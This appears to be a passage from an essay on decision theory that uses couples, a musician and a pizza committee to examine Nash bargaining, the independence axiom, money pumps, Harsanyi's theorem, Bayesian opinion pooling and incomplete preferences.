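The lottery does better when a person can learn from her mistakes. Garrabrant imagines a hypothesis that is correct about everything except that it predicts wolves will eat anyone who takes a certain action. A person who maximises expected reward and gives this hypothesis enough credence will never take the action, so she will never find out that there are no wolves. With Thompson sampling, she sometimes takes it, and the false hypothesis loses credence each time she returns unharmed. If the true hypothesis starts with some credence, her probability of choosing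 the best action approaches 1. But this result depends on her being able to keep playing after a bad outcome. If there are wolves, she may take the action and be eaten before she has learned anything.

A commenter on the same post objects that the lottery selects only actions that are best under some hypothesis and ignores those that are good under all of them. Suppose a suitcase has a six-digit lock. A correct guess is worth 10, a wrong guess is worth 1 and passing is worth 9. Whatever the combination is, the best action is to enter it, so Thompson sampling always guesses. Its expected reward on the first try is barely above 1, while passing guarantees 9.

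The musician could make the same mistake. Suppose teaching music would be nearly as good as the orchestra if the orchestra survives, and nearly as good as law if it fails. Teaching isn't the best career in either case, so the lottery would never select it. Nash bargaining between the two hypotheses could select it, because it takes into account how good each career is under each hypothesis, not only which is best. Garrabrant agrees that Nash bargaining could be applied directly to the hypotheses, but the result would depend on where the zero of each hypothesis's utility scale is set.

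## Proportional control and the independence axiom

A Kelly bettor obeys the independence axiom because she maximises the expected value of a fixed function of her wealth, its logarithm. Nash bargaining between subagents with different values can violate the axiom. It multiplies the subagents' expected utilities, so a lottery can score higher than every outcome it might produce, which is impossible when maximising expected utility. Garrabrant accepts that Nash bargaining conflicts with independence, and he rejects the axiom.

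### A couple choosing a city

His example is a married couple deciding where to settle. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would be excellent for him and about as good as Boston for Alice. They have agreed to go if the offer comes, so they only need to decide where to live if it doesn't.

Garrabrant gives no utilities, so suppose that Alice values Atlanta at 3 and Boston and California at 1 each, that Bob values Atlanta at 1, Boston at 3 and California at 9, and that Alice and Bob each get 0 if they can't agree. Under the product rule, they choose the plan with the highest product of their expected utilities.

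| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Fair coin toss between the two | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 1.4 | 7.4 | 10.36 |
| 80% California, otherwise coin toss | 1.2 | 7.6 | 9.12 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 1 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

With no chance of California, the product is (1 + 2a)(3 − 2a), where a is the probability that they go to Atlanta. This is highest when a is one half, so they should toss a coin. With an 80% chance of California, the product is (1 + 0.4a)(7.8 − 0.4a), which keeps rising until a reaches 1, so they should choose Atlanta if the job falls through. Alice gets her way in that case because Bob expects to do so well from the job.

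This violates independence. The couple prefer the toss to Atlanta, but when we mix both with the same 80% chance of California, they prefer the plan with Atlanta. (In Garrabrant's own telling, Bob's preference is stronger than Alice's, so they would choose Boston if California were not a possibility.)

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag 2024) gives a short proof that the conflict appears even without California. The couple prefer the toss to Atlanta. Atlanta is the same as a half chance of Atlanta plus another half chance of Atlanta, so the toss differs from it only in replacing one of those halves with Boston. By independence, the couple must prefer Boston to Atlanta. But they also prefer the toss to Boston, and the same reasoning requires them to prefer Atlanta to Boston. The proof covers any bargaining rule that treats the parties symmetrically and respects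 the Pareto condition.

### Paying twice for the same plan

Someone who knows how the couple choose could take money from them. Suppose they initially plan to go to California if the offer comes and to toss a coin otherwise.

1. Before they hear about the job, a trader offers to replace the coin toss with Atlanta for a small fee. This raises the product from 9.12 to 10.36, so they pay.
2. If the offer comes, they go to California, as they would have done anyway, but without the fee.
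3. If it doesn't come, they are due to move to Atlanta. Judged afresh, Atlanta scores 3 and a toss scores 4, so they pay a second fee to have the toss back.

They lose money whatever happens and gain nothing. If they judge afresh after each toss, they lose even more. Whether the coin lands on Atlanta or Boston, a new toss again scores 4 against 3, so they would pay to toss again indefinitely.

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay attacking the axiom, traces the best version of this argument to the economist Peter Hammond, who showed in 1988 that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply independence. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan you made. Consequentialism here means that each choice depends only on what can still happen. The couple in the example violated dynamic consistency, but they could give up consequentialism instead.

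Garrabrant replies that the couple chose Atlanta because Bob was doing so well in the worlds where he got the job, and that they keep counting those worlds after learning that they don't live in one. They therefore turn down the second trade, and the trader can't take both fees. Garrabrant calls such agents updateless. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a similar policy in 1990, which he called resolute choice.

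The reply requires the couple to remember how likely the offer was, because the right fallback depends on it. With these utilities, they should go to Atlanta for certain if the chance of an offer was at least 20%, but only with probability 0.72 if it was 10%. Once the offer has fallen through, Bob has a reason to remember it as unlikely. Garrabrant also wants them to follow the policy they would have chosen, even if they never discussed one. In that case, they also need to agree on when they would have chosen it, since the odds may have changed from month to month.

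The couple could rely on foresight instead. If they know they will want the coin toss back, they won't pay to give it up, so they never pay twice for the same thing. But they end up with a plan that scores 9.12 when one that scores 10.36 was available, and they would pay someone to commit them to Atlanta. Elliott Thornley, commenting on the essay, points out that this still counts as a money pump on the usual definition, which covers anyone who pays for something they could have kept for free.

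Gustafsson thinks resoluteness fails too. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he claims to have a compelling money pump for independence, and he lists sticking to a plan among the influential objections to such arguments. Thornley summarises Gustafsson's answer as a dilemma. When the offer fails, the couple either still prefer the toss, and so act against their preferences by moving to Atlanta, or now prefer Atlanta, and so have abandoned the preferences they were supposed to be defending.

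The essay's author responds that an agent can have preferences about whole plans from the start, and that these needn't change along the way. This escapes the dilemma, but it means the couple have no fixed preference between Atlanta and a coin toss, only preferences that depend on what might have happened. The essay's main example is also disputed. The author claims that bettors who maximise the long-run growth of their wealth sensibly violate independence. Another commenter objected that someone with logarithmic utility obeys the axiom and would make the same bets when winnings compound. The author replied that the two kinds of bettor bet differently when winnings add up instead of compounding.

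One of Garrabrant's critics proposes a fuller description of the outcomes that would let the couple keep independence. Their utility function would depend on whether the offer came, so that Atlanta after a failed offer is a different outcome from Atlanta without one. That isn't quite enough, because the couple's choice also depends on how probable the offer was. But if the description of an outcome includes the odds of everything that didn't happen, any behaviour will satisfy the axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* makes the same complaint about attempts to explain away the choices in Allais's lotteries.

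### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a whole which obeys independence has very little freedom in how it combines its subagents. The version of his theorem given by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, has these assumptions:

- Each subagent ranks lotteries by expected utility, and all of them use the same probabilities.
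- The whole also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The Pareto condition holds for lotteries, in a stronger form: the whole finds one lottery at least as good as another if every subagent does, and strictly prefers it if some subagent also does.

It follows that the whole must rank options by a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, with positive weights.

In the proof for two subagents, each one's utility runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. Let W(a, b) be the whole's utility when the first subagent gets utility a and the second gets utility b, with W(0, 0) = 0.

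Compare two lotteries. One gives an even chance of (a, b) or (0, 0), and the other an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, b). The first subagent has an even chance of a or 0 in both lotteries, and the second has an even chance of b or 0 in both. Neither subagent cares which lottery it faces, so by the Pareto condition the whole doesn't either. Their expected utilities for the whole are therefore equal, which gives

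W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

By the definition of its utility scale, the first subagent is indifferent between getting a for certain and getting 1 with probability a and otherwise 0. If the second gets 0 in any case, the whole must be indifferent too, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). Likewise, W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1). Hence

W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1),

which is a weighted sum.

The proof assumes that any outcome for one subagent can occur with any outcome for the other, which isn't true of a couple who must live in the same city. Harsanyi relied on this assumption in 1955 but stated it only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it is harmless in ethics, where we can consider merely possible situations. Peitler and Schlag prove the theorem without it, using linear algebra, though the weights may then not be unique.

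With equal weights, Atlanta, Boston and the coin toss all score 4. With an 80% chance of California, all three score 8.8. If we give Alice slightly more weight, Atlanta wins with or without California, and if we give Bob slightly more, Boston does. No choice of weights makes the couple prefer the coin toss to both cities.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the whole violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum of the subagents' utility functions.

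A weighted sum can still favour equality between the parties. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with nothing have about 3.2. But equal chances add nothing to a weighted sum. If one person must get everything, tossing a coin to decide who gets it is, by this measure, no better than handing it to one of them. Some critics, starting with the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, have rejected independence for this kind of reason.

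### A preference or a procedure

Some of Garrabrant's critics accept that a couple might sensibly use the product rule but deny that it describes a preference. Groups need rules that members will accept and can't easily manipulate, and such rules may lack properties we expect of preferences. On this view, the product rule is a procedure for governing several parties, and only a weighted sum can count as the group's preference. Peitler and Schlag likewise think that an arbitrator should choose by a ranking that obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

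One critic adds that the couple could do better with insurance. If California fell through, they could move to Boston and Bob could more than compensate Alice, leaving both better off than in Atlanta.

Garrabrant agrees that if Alice and Bob could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise their total utility and compensate each other afterwards. He chose a large, lifelong decision because compensation may not be possible there. He asks why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. He thinks it also makes sense for one person to treat her different kinds of preferences this way.

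A commenter on Garrabrant's argument describes two AI systems considering a merger. One gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. A merged system that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, however small the difference, so the system with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept an even chance of each goal being pursued. Another commenter suggests that the two systems toss a coin, then build a system with only the winner's goal.

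That solution supports the critics, since the system the parties build obeys independence and the coin toss belongs only to the agreement that created it. But it works because the losing goal disappears. If the musician tossed a coin between law and the orchestra and law lost, she would still want security and could want to toss again. She would have to hold herself to her policy, which the new system wouldn't need to do. So Garrabrant's case seems stronger for a person with lasting, conflicting desires than for parties who can merge into a new system.

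### Where to put zero

The product rule does not require the parties' utilities to be in comparable units. If we double all of Alice's utilities, every product doubles and the order of the plans stays the same. But the choice depends on each party's zero point, which is the utility they would get without agreement.

So far, both have had a zero of 0. Suppose instead that if they couldn't agree, they would separate and Bob would pursue the California job alone. He would have an 80% chance of 9 and otherwise, let us say, 0, for an expected utility of 7.2. Measured from there, his gain is only 0.2 from the plan with Atlanta and 0.6 from the plan with Boston:

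| If the offer fails | Alice's gain | Bob's gain, zero at 0 | Product | Bob's gain, zero at 7.2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1.4 | 7.4 | 10.36 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Coin toss | 1.2 | 7.6 | 9.12 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Boston | 1 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

They now choose Boston for certain, although neither has changed their mind about any city. With the first zero, the job is a benefit Bob gets from the marriage, so Alice deserves something in return. With the second, he could have had the job without the marriage, so Alice has to make staying worth his while. The mathematics doesn't determine which description is fair.

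Alice and Bob can separate if they don't agree, but the musician's wishes for security and for making music belong to the same person, so it is unclear how well her wish for security would be satisfied without agreement. The zero for that wish could be the worst career she is considering or her current job. Garrabrant's betting examples avoid this difficulty because having no money is a natural zero. He considers the lack of a general way to choose the zero a serious limitation of his approach.

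The zero point also makes group boundaries matter again. Suppose two couples are choosing a joint project, and each of the four people would get 0 alone. Under one plan, the product of the two partners' utilities is 10 for the first couple and 4 for the second. Under another plan, the products are 6 and 7. If all four people bargain together, they choose the second plan, because 6 × 7 = 42 is more than 10 × 4 = 40. If each couple instead bargains as a unit, and their products would be 5 and 3 without a deal between the couples, the first plan scores (10 − 5) × (4 − 3) = 5 and the second scores (6 − 5) × (7 − 3) = 4, so they choose the first.

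Harsanyi's sum has the opposite difficulty. Moving the zero of a party's utility scale adds the same amount to every option, so the ranking stays the same, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Peitler and Schlag set them by rescaling each party's utilities to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, then adding. If failing to agree counts as the worst option and Atlanta and Boston are the only cities available, they tie at 1.33. If California is also available, Bob's original utilities are divided by nine, and Atlanta beats Boston by 1.11 to 0.67.

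For bargaining, Peitler and Schlag recommend rescaling by the current menu. The couple would then prefer Atlanta to Boston while California was available and be indifferent between the two once it wasn't. For policymaking, they recommend rescaling by every option that could arise in that setting, available or not, so that decisions stay consistent over time. The couple would then still prefer Atlanta to Boston even after the job fell through.

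## Subagents who differ in both beliefs and values

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all the subagents use the same probabilities, but a person's motives may each come with a different view of the facts. If subagents disagree about both facts and values, they can all favour the same option for incompatible reasons.

### Unanimity for opposite reasons

Suppose the orchestra offers the musician a long contract. If the orchestra survives, she will play there for years. If it fails, she will get enough severance pay to travel for a year. The subagent that wants to play values the contract at +1 if the orchestra survives and −1 if it fails. The subagent that wants to travel values it at −1 if the orchestra survives and +1 if it fails. Both value turning the contract down at 0, and both subtract 0.1 from the contract's value for the effort of negotiating it.

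| | Credence in survival | Value if it survives | Value if it fails | Expected value after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to play | 0.9 | +1 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Wish to travel | 0.1 | −1 | +1 | 0.7 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

Both desires favour signing, so under the Pareto condition she should sign. But if she averages their beliefs and their values, she should refuse. Her exact credence makes no difference, because the averaged values are zero whether or not the orchestra survives.

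The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin named this pattern "spurious unanimity" in 1997, as *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) recounts. She could still choose what both desires favour by giving the same desire more weight on both facts and values. If the wish to play had 90% of the weight on both, she would have a credence of 0.82 in survival and expect about 0.41 from the contract. But she would then go against both desires in some other choice.

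### Why no compromise respects every agreement

Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, imagines an insurer who asks a panel of experts which version of a new policy they prefer, without asking for their probabilities. The insurer wants to respect every preference the experts share and also to maximise expected utility. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish had proved in 1989 that this is generally impossible with two experts. The assumptions are:

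- Each subagent, and the whole, maximises expected utility with one probability function and one utility function.
- An outcome is worth the same whichever state of the world it occurs in.
- Any outcome, or any lottery over outcomes, can occur in any state.
- The subagents have different probabilities. Their utility functions also differ by more than the choice of zero and unit, and are not exact opposites.

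If the whole must prefer whatever both subagents prefer, it has to copy one subagent's probabilities and utilities completely. The stronger Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem also requires the whole to side with one subagent when the other is indifferent, so even copying one subagent violates this condition.

Suppose the musician adds the expected utilities of her two desires. Only the wish to play values a recital, and only the wish to travel values a plane ticket, each at 1. A recital for certain is then worth 1 to her, and a recital only if the orchestra survives is worth 0.9, so her credence in survival must be 0.9. A ticket for certain is also worth 1, but a ticket only if the orchestra survives is worth 0.1, so her credence must be 0.1. The difficulty arises because no single credence fits how she values both prizes.

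The general proof for two subagents follows the same steps. Under the Pareto condition, the whole's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the subagents' expected utilities, even if their probabilities differ. Call the weights a and b. Let p and q be the subagents' credences in some state, and r the whole's. Let u(x), v(x) and w(x) be the values that the first subagent, the second subagent and the whole give to a prize x, measured from an outcome worth 0 to all three. If she receives x only in that state,

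r × w(x) = a × p × u(x) + b × q × v(x).

If she receives x for certain, w(x) = a × u(x) + b × v(x). Substituting this into the first equation gives

a(r − p) × u(x) + b(r − q) × v(x) = 0.

This has to hold for every prize, and u and v aren't proportional, so both a(r − p) and b(r − q) must be zero. In a state where p and q differ, r can't equal both, so at least one of the weights a and b is zero and the other subagent dictates. The stronger Pareto condition requires both weights to be positive, so it can't be met.

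If the subagents have the same probabilities, the equation holds with r = p = q, which is Harsanyi's case. If they have the same values, the whole can adopt those values and a weighted average of their probabilities.

With three or more subagents, compromises may exist when one subagent's probabilities or utilities are a combination of the others', as Mongin (1995) notes in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*. Suppose one subagent values only recitals and gives survival a credence of 0.4, another values only travel and gives it 0.3, and a third values both equally and gives it 0.6. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 1, the group can give survival a credence of 0.5 whatever the prize. This depends on the third subagent's values being an exact combination of the other two's.

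### Restricting the Pareto condition

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) apply the Pareto condition only to options whose results depend on events to which all the subagents assign the same probability. The whole therefore doesn't have to endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs, and the musician may refuse the contract. Under this condition, the whole's utility function and probabilities must each be a weighted sum of those of the subagents.

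A looser test counts some agreements between subagents with different credences. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, ask whether any single belief would justify the choice for everyone if they all held it. The wish to play favours the contract only if its credence in survival is above 0.55, and the wish to travel only if its credence is below 0.45, so no shared belief would justify the contract for both. If both wishes needed a credence above 0.55, and one had 0.6 and the other 0.9, their agreement would count. The argument for this test is that tastes can't be wrong, whereas if people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken.

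Even people with identical credences in a claim can disagree about the reasons for it. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, describes people who all want Britain to stay in the European Union because they think that leaving would harm the economy. Some think that government advisers said so and were right, while others think that the advisers denied it and were wrong.

Subagents can also agree only because each lacks what the other knows. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this under the name "complementary ignorance". In the earlier example, two people each saw a different coin land heads. Each has a credence of 0.5 that both did, so neither would pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if both coins show heads. Because their credences match, the condition in Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's paper requires the pair to refuse the ticket too, although together they know that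 buying it would earn them $40.

Dietrich therefore limits the Pareto condition to cases where the subagents agree on every probability. This avoids all spurious unanimity, but it gives no guidance on how to choose when their probabilities differ.

### Pooling beliefs first

The musician could instead combine her subagents' probabilities into one set, combine their values separately, and maximise expected utility with the results. The two best-known ways to pool probabilities are:

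- **Linear pooling:** take a weighted average of the subagents' probabilities.
- **Geometric pooling:** for each state, raise each subagent's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results, then rescale so that the probabilities of all the states add up to 1.

Dietrich compares them using two gentlemen who are deciding whether to fight a duel. The first wins if he is stronger. The second wins if he is stronger or if he has a superior weapon. Then both learn that he has no such weapon, and each updates by Bayes' rule. With equal weights, their probabilities are:

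| | First gentleman | Second gentleman | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the news** | | | | |
| First is stronger | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.504 |
| Second is stronger | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.122 |
| Second has a superior weapon | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.374 |
| **After the news** | | | | |
| First is stronger | 0.944 | 0.50 | 0.722 | 0.805 |
| Second is stronger | 0.056 | 0.50 | 0.278 | 0.195 |

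Both gentlemen value winning at 1 and not fighting at 0, but the first values losing at −5 and the second values it at 0. With these values, both want to fight before and after the news. Their averaged values are 0.5 if the first wins and −2 if the second wins. Before the news, a duel has an expected value of about −0.75 under the linear pool and −0.74 under the geometric pool, so under either pool the pair should not fight, even though both want to.

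If the pair pool their credences after the news, the duel has an expected value of 0.01 with geometric pooling and −0.19 with linear pooling. If they had pooled linearly before the news and then applied Bayes' rule, their credence that the first is stronger would have risen from 0.5 to 0.5/0.6, or 0.833, and the duel's expected value would have been 0.08. The decision to fight therefore depends on whether they pool before or after the news if they pool linearly, but not if they pool geometrically.

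Dietrich proves that, with three or more states, only geometric pooling of beliefs combined with a weighted sum of values gives a group that updates by Bayes' rule, responds continuously to its members' preferences and satisfies his limited Pareto condition. He also shows that linear pooling can't be fixed by letting its weights depend on the members' current preferences, unless one member dictates the beliefs.

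A linear pool can update by Bayes' rule if its weights depend on track record, as in the betting market. The first gentleman gave a probability of 0.9 to what they learned and the second gave it 0.3, so equal weights would become 0.75 and 0.25, and the linear pool would be 0.833, as Bayes' rule requires. This gives more weight to the member who predicted better, which seems right if weights are meant to reflect epistemic standing. A geometric pool with fixed weights also updates correctly, but it never gives the better forecaster more say.

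Geometric pooling also gives more influence to extreme credences than linear pooling does, whether or not evidence supports them. If one subagent gives survival a probability of 0.9999 and another gives it 0.5, the linear pool is 0.75 and the geometric pool is 0.99. If any subagent with positive weight gives a state zero probability, the geometric pool does too.

How the musician divides up the possibilities matters here too. Suppose both subagents give survival a credence of 0.5. One gives 0.49 to failure through rising rents and 0.01 to failure through a strike, and the other swaps those two figures. Geometric pooling gives survival a credence of 0.78, or 0.5 if she merges the two kinds of failure. The higher figure might be reasonable if each subagent has good evidence against one of the causes. Linear pooling gives 0.5 either way.

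Like averaging, geometric pooling also fails to combine separate evidence. If two subagents each move from 0.5 to 0.8 on different evidence, Bayes' rule justifies a credence of 0.94, but both pools give 0.8. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, by Stewart and Ojea Quintana, describes a method due to Dietrich that multiplies the subagents' probabilities without weighting them. With a neutral starting point, it gives 0.94. If both subagents had read the same accounts, 0.8 would be right, and multiplying would count the evidence twice.

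### Letting values depend on the state

The impossibility proof assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state. This isn't always plausible. For example, money may be worth less to someone after death, and the musician may care more about a plane ticket if the orchestra has failed.

Without this assumption, a weighted sum of the subagents' expected utilities satisfies every version of the Pareto condition, and the musician signs the contract. But her preferences no longer reveal her beliefs. A recital that she gets only if the orchestra survives is worth 0.9 to her, and one that she gets only if it fails is worth 0.1. For a ticket, the two values are swapped. All her choices fit a credence of 0.5 in survival, with a recital valued at 1.8 if the orchestra survives and 0.2 if it fails. They also all fit a credence of 0.9, with a recital valued at 1 in both cases and a ticket valued at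 0.11 if the orchestra survives and 9 if it fails.

Mongin therefore thinks that this solution loses too much of what it means to act on probabilities. He considers recovering the probabilities by asking what people would choose if they had particular credences. If the Pareto condition also applies to these hypothetical choices, someone must again dictate the probabilities across any group of states in which the subagents' values differ enough.

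His example is two holidaymakers, one adventurous and one quiet. In good weather, the adventurous one cares only about the choice between rock climbing and canoeing, and the quiet one only about the choice between a picnic and a swim. If neither has any preference among the four in bad weather, that state causes no conflict. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, finds that two agents can compromise only under "very restrictive" conditions, even when their values can depend on the state.

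### Pooling into a set of probabilities

The musician could also give up a complete ranking, which was one way around Arrow's theorem. *Joint desirability foundations of social choice and opinion pooling* (Casanova, Miranda and Zaffalon) shows that for subagents with both beliefs and values, the only democratic rule under Arrow-style conditions is again unanimity. Under this rule, she would sign the contract but have no view whenever her desires disagreed.

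Stewart and Ojea Quintana apply a similar idea to beliefs. They pool probabilities into a set that contains every subagent's probabilities and all weighted averages of them. In the duel, the pair's credence that the first gentleman is stronger would be the whole range from 0.15 to 0.85. After the news, the range would be 0.5 to 0.944, whether they pooled before or after hearing it.

The argument comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who distinguished agreement at the start of an inquiry from agreement at its end. Two people who disagree can begin by ruling out only the probabilities that both reject, and then gather evidence. Averaging their probabilities to 0.5 would commit them to a number that neither had accepted and that no new evidence supported.

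A set of credences can also jointly satisfy conditions that no single pool can, except in trivial cases. The range for an event depends only on the subagents' credences in that event, as with linear pooling, and the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter, as with geometric pooling. The set also preserves the subagents' agreement that two events are independent, which an average can lose. Suppose one subagent gives each event a credence of 0.9, another gives each 0.1, and both consider the events independent. The linear pool gives each event 0.5 but gives both together 0.41, rather than the 0.25 that independence requires, so learning that one occurred raises the probability of the other. With the set, the range for the second event stays at 0.1 to 0.9 after learning that the first occurred.

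However, the set has no weights, so a hunch widens the range as much as a well-supported belief does. The whole agent also doesn't fully adopt what one subagent learns privately. Stewart and Ojea Quintana defend this on the grounds that private information isn't yet common ground.

A set of probabilities doesn't settle what to do about the contract, because the answer depends on how the musician combines them with values:

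- If she averages her desires' values, the contract is worth −0.1 at every credence from 0.1 to 0.9, so she refuses.
- If she keeps each desire's values with its own credence, both pairs favour signing.
- If she considers every credence with every desire's values, she is undecided, because a credence of 0.9 with the wish to travel's values gives −0.9.

Levi accepted that such a set could violate the Pareto condition, and he rejected the condition. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) describes a "belief-neutral" criterion that Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed in 2014. The criterion ranks one policy above another only if the first is better under every weighted average of the individuals' beliefs, so it leaves many policies unranked.

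Sometimes each subagent also has imprecise beliefs. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) applies the Pareto condition only to preferences that hold despite this imprecision. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) finds that a principle that also takes account of unexpressed opinions, and so respects shared indecision, usually makes one subagent's values dictate the whole's. The cause is again spurious unanimity, which can arise even when all the subagents have the same set of probabilities.

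### When the subagents' own preferences are incomplete

A subagent may also be unsure how to rank options when every probability is known. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, represents such a subagent by a set of utility functions and looks for a rule that works for all possible sets. He proves that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Pareto indifference:** if every utility function of every subagent gives two options equal utility, the whole is indifferent between them.
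- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the whole's ranking of two options depends only on the utilities that the subagents' functions give to those two.
- **Completeness** and the **independence axiom** for the whole's preferences.
- **Non-triviality:** the whole isn't always indifferent between all options.

If every subagent has a single utility function, a weighted sum meets all of the conditions, but sets of utility functions cause trouble. Suppose one subagent's functions put law between 1 point worse and 3 points better than the orchestra. If we widen this range to run from 3 points worse to 3 points better, and do the same for every other subagent, the two careers are in symmetrical positions. A whole with complete preferences must then be indifferent between them. Danan shows that under the independence axiom, whatever the whole concludes from the wider ranges must also hold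 for the narrower ones. The whole must therefore have been indifferent with the original ranges too, and the same reasoning applies to every pair of options.

Choosing one utility function from each set and adding them up doesn't avoid the result, because this method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. In earlier work with Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon, Danan showed that such a sum is possible for one fixed collection of preferences, though its weights are hard to determine.

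Two kinds of rule survive if we relax a condition. An example with equal weights shows how they differ. Suppose the musician's wish for security has one utility function, and her wish to make music has two, because she can't decide whether playing in an amateur quartet would count for as much as playing professionally:

| | Law | Orchestra | Coin toss between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
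| Music, if amateur playing counts for less | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Music, if it counts equally | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average of security and the first music function | 4 | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| Average of security and the second music function | 6 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Lower of the two averages | 4 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

If we drop completeness and keep the Pareto condition and the independence axiom, the whole ranks one option at least as high as another only if every average does. This leaves all three options in the table unranked. Danan's general rule also allows a set of weightings for the subagents, in which case a ranking must hold under every weighting in the set. If the set includes every possible weighting, all the subagents' utility functions must agree on the ranking.

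If we keep completeness and weaken the independence axiom, the whole can score each option by its lowest average. Danan derives this rule by also assuming aversion to inequality between subagents. The musician then prefers the coin toss to the orchestra and the orchestra to law, which violates independence in the same way as the couple's choice of a city.

Danan also combines the two rules. The whole follows the averages where they all agree on a ranking, and uses a complete ranking only where they don't. Under one set of conditions, the complete ranking must order options by their lowest average. Under weaker conditions, it can order them by α times their lowest average plus 1 − α times their highest, for some α between 0 and 1. In the table, the order is coin toss, orchestra, law if α is above one half, and the reverse if it is below. At one half, all three tie at 5. The conditions don't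 determine α, so the musician has to decide how much weight to give the worst case.

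## Requiring unanimity, and the incomplete preferences that result

Danan's first rule leaves two options unranked whenever the averages disagree. A unanimity rule is stricter because it accepts a change only if no subagent objects, so one subagent's gain can never outweigh another's loss. This is also the rule that escaped Arrow's theorem.

### A committee that orders pizza

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, illustrates the rule with a committee of two that must agree on any change of pizza. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Each gets a utility of 1 from a pizza with the right topping and 0 from any other:

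| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

We can draw the committee's preferences as a graph, with arrows from cheese to pepperoni and to mushroom, and from each of those to the pizza with both toppings. If a path of arrows leads from one pizza to another, the committee prefers the second. No path leads from pepperoni to mushroom or from mushroom to pepperoni, so the committee prefers neither to the other.

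The table's two columns can also be used to plot each pizza as a point, with the pepperoni lover's utility on the horizontal axis and the mushroom lover's on the vertical. The committee accepts moves right, up or both, and rejects any move that goes even partly left or down. Switching from pepperoni at (1, 0) to mushroom at (0, 1) means moving left, and switching back means moving down, so one member always objects and the committee keeps whichever pizza it has.

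The committee has a preference gap, since the pepperoni lover would veto even a slightly better mushroom pizza, say one with a crisper base. But no trader can charge the committee for a series of swaps that ends with its original pizza. Every swap it accepts leaves each member at least as well off, and every member would be worse off with the original pizza and less money.

### How many members it takes

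A committee of this kind can reproduce any finite set of preferences that contains no cycles. Suppose a person leaves two options unranked. We can put either one above the other and add whatever follows by transitivity. This can't create a cycle, because a cycle would mean that she had already ranked the two the other way round. Repeating the step gives a complete ranking that agrees with every preference she has. Since we can start with any unranked pair and rank it either way, each option in the pair comes out higher in some of the complete rankings. A committee with one member for each of these rankings therefore agrees on exactly the preferences she started with. In mathematical terms, a partial order is the intersection of its complete extensions.

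The least number of members that will do is called the order dimension, as Aryal (2025) notes in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*. It is one for a person who ranks everything and two for the pizza committee. With olives as a third topping there are eight possible pizzas, and someone who always welcomes an extra topping but never trades toppings against each other needs three members. She has no preference between pepperoni alone and mushrooms with olives, so some member must rank pepperoni alone higher. Likewise, some member must rank mushrooms alone above pepperoni with olives. If one member did both, it would rank

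pepperoni alone > mushrooms with olives ≥ mushrooms alone > pepperoni with olives ≥ pepperoni alone,

which is a cycle. The same goes for any two toppings, so each one needs its own member.

Different committees can make the same choices. For the original four pizzas, one member could rank them, from worst to best, as cheese, mushroom, pepperoni and both toppings, and another could swap the middle two. We therefore can't tell which subagents someone has by observing her choices.

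### Adding lotteries

Wentworth's model covers only options whose results are certain, and he left extending it to uncertainty as an open problem. Economists had already solved much of this problem for lotteries with known probabilities. In 1962, Aumann dropped completeness and kept the other von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but one of his theorems turned out to be false. His 1964 correction showed that the theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

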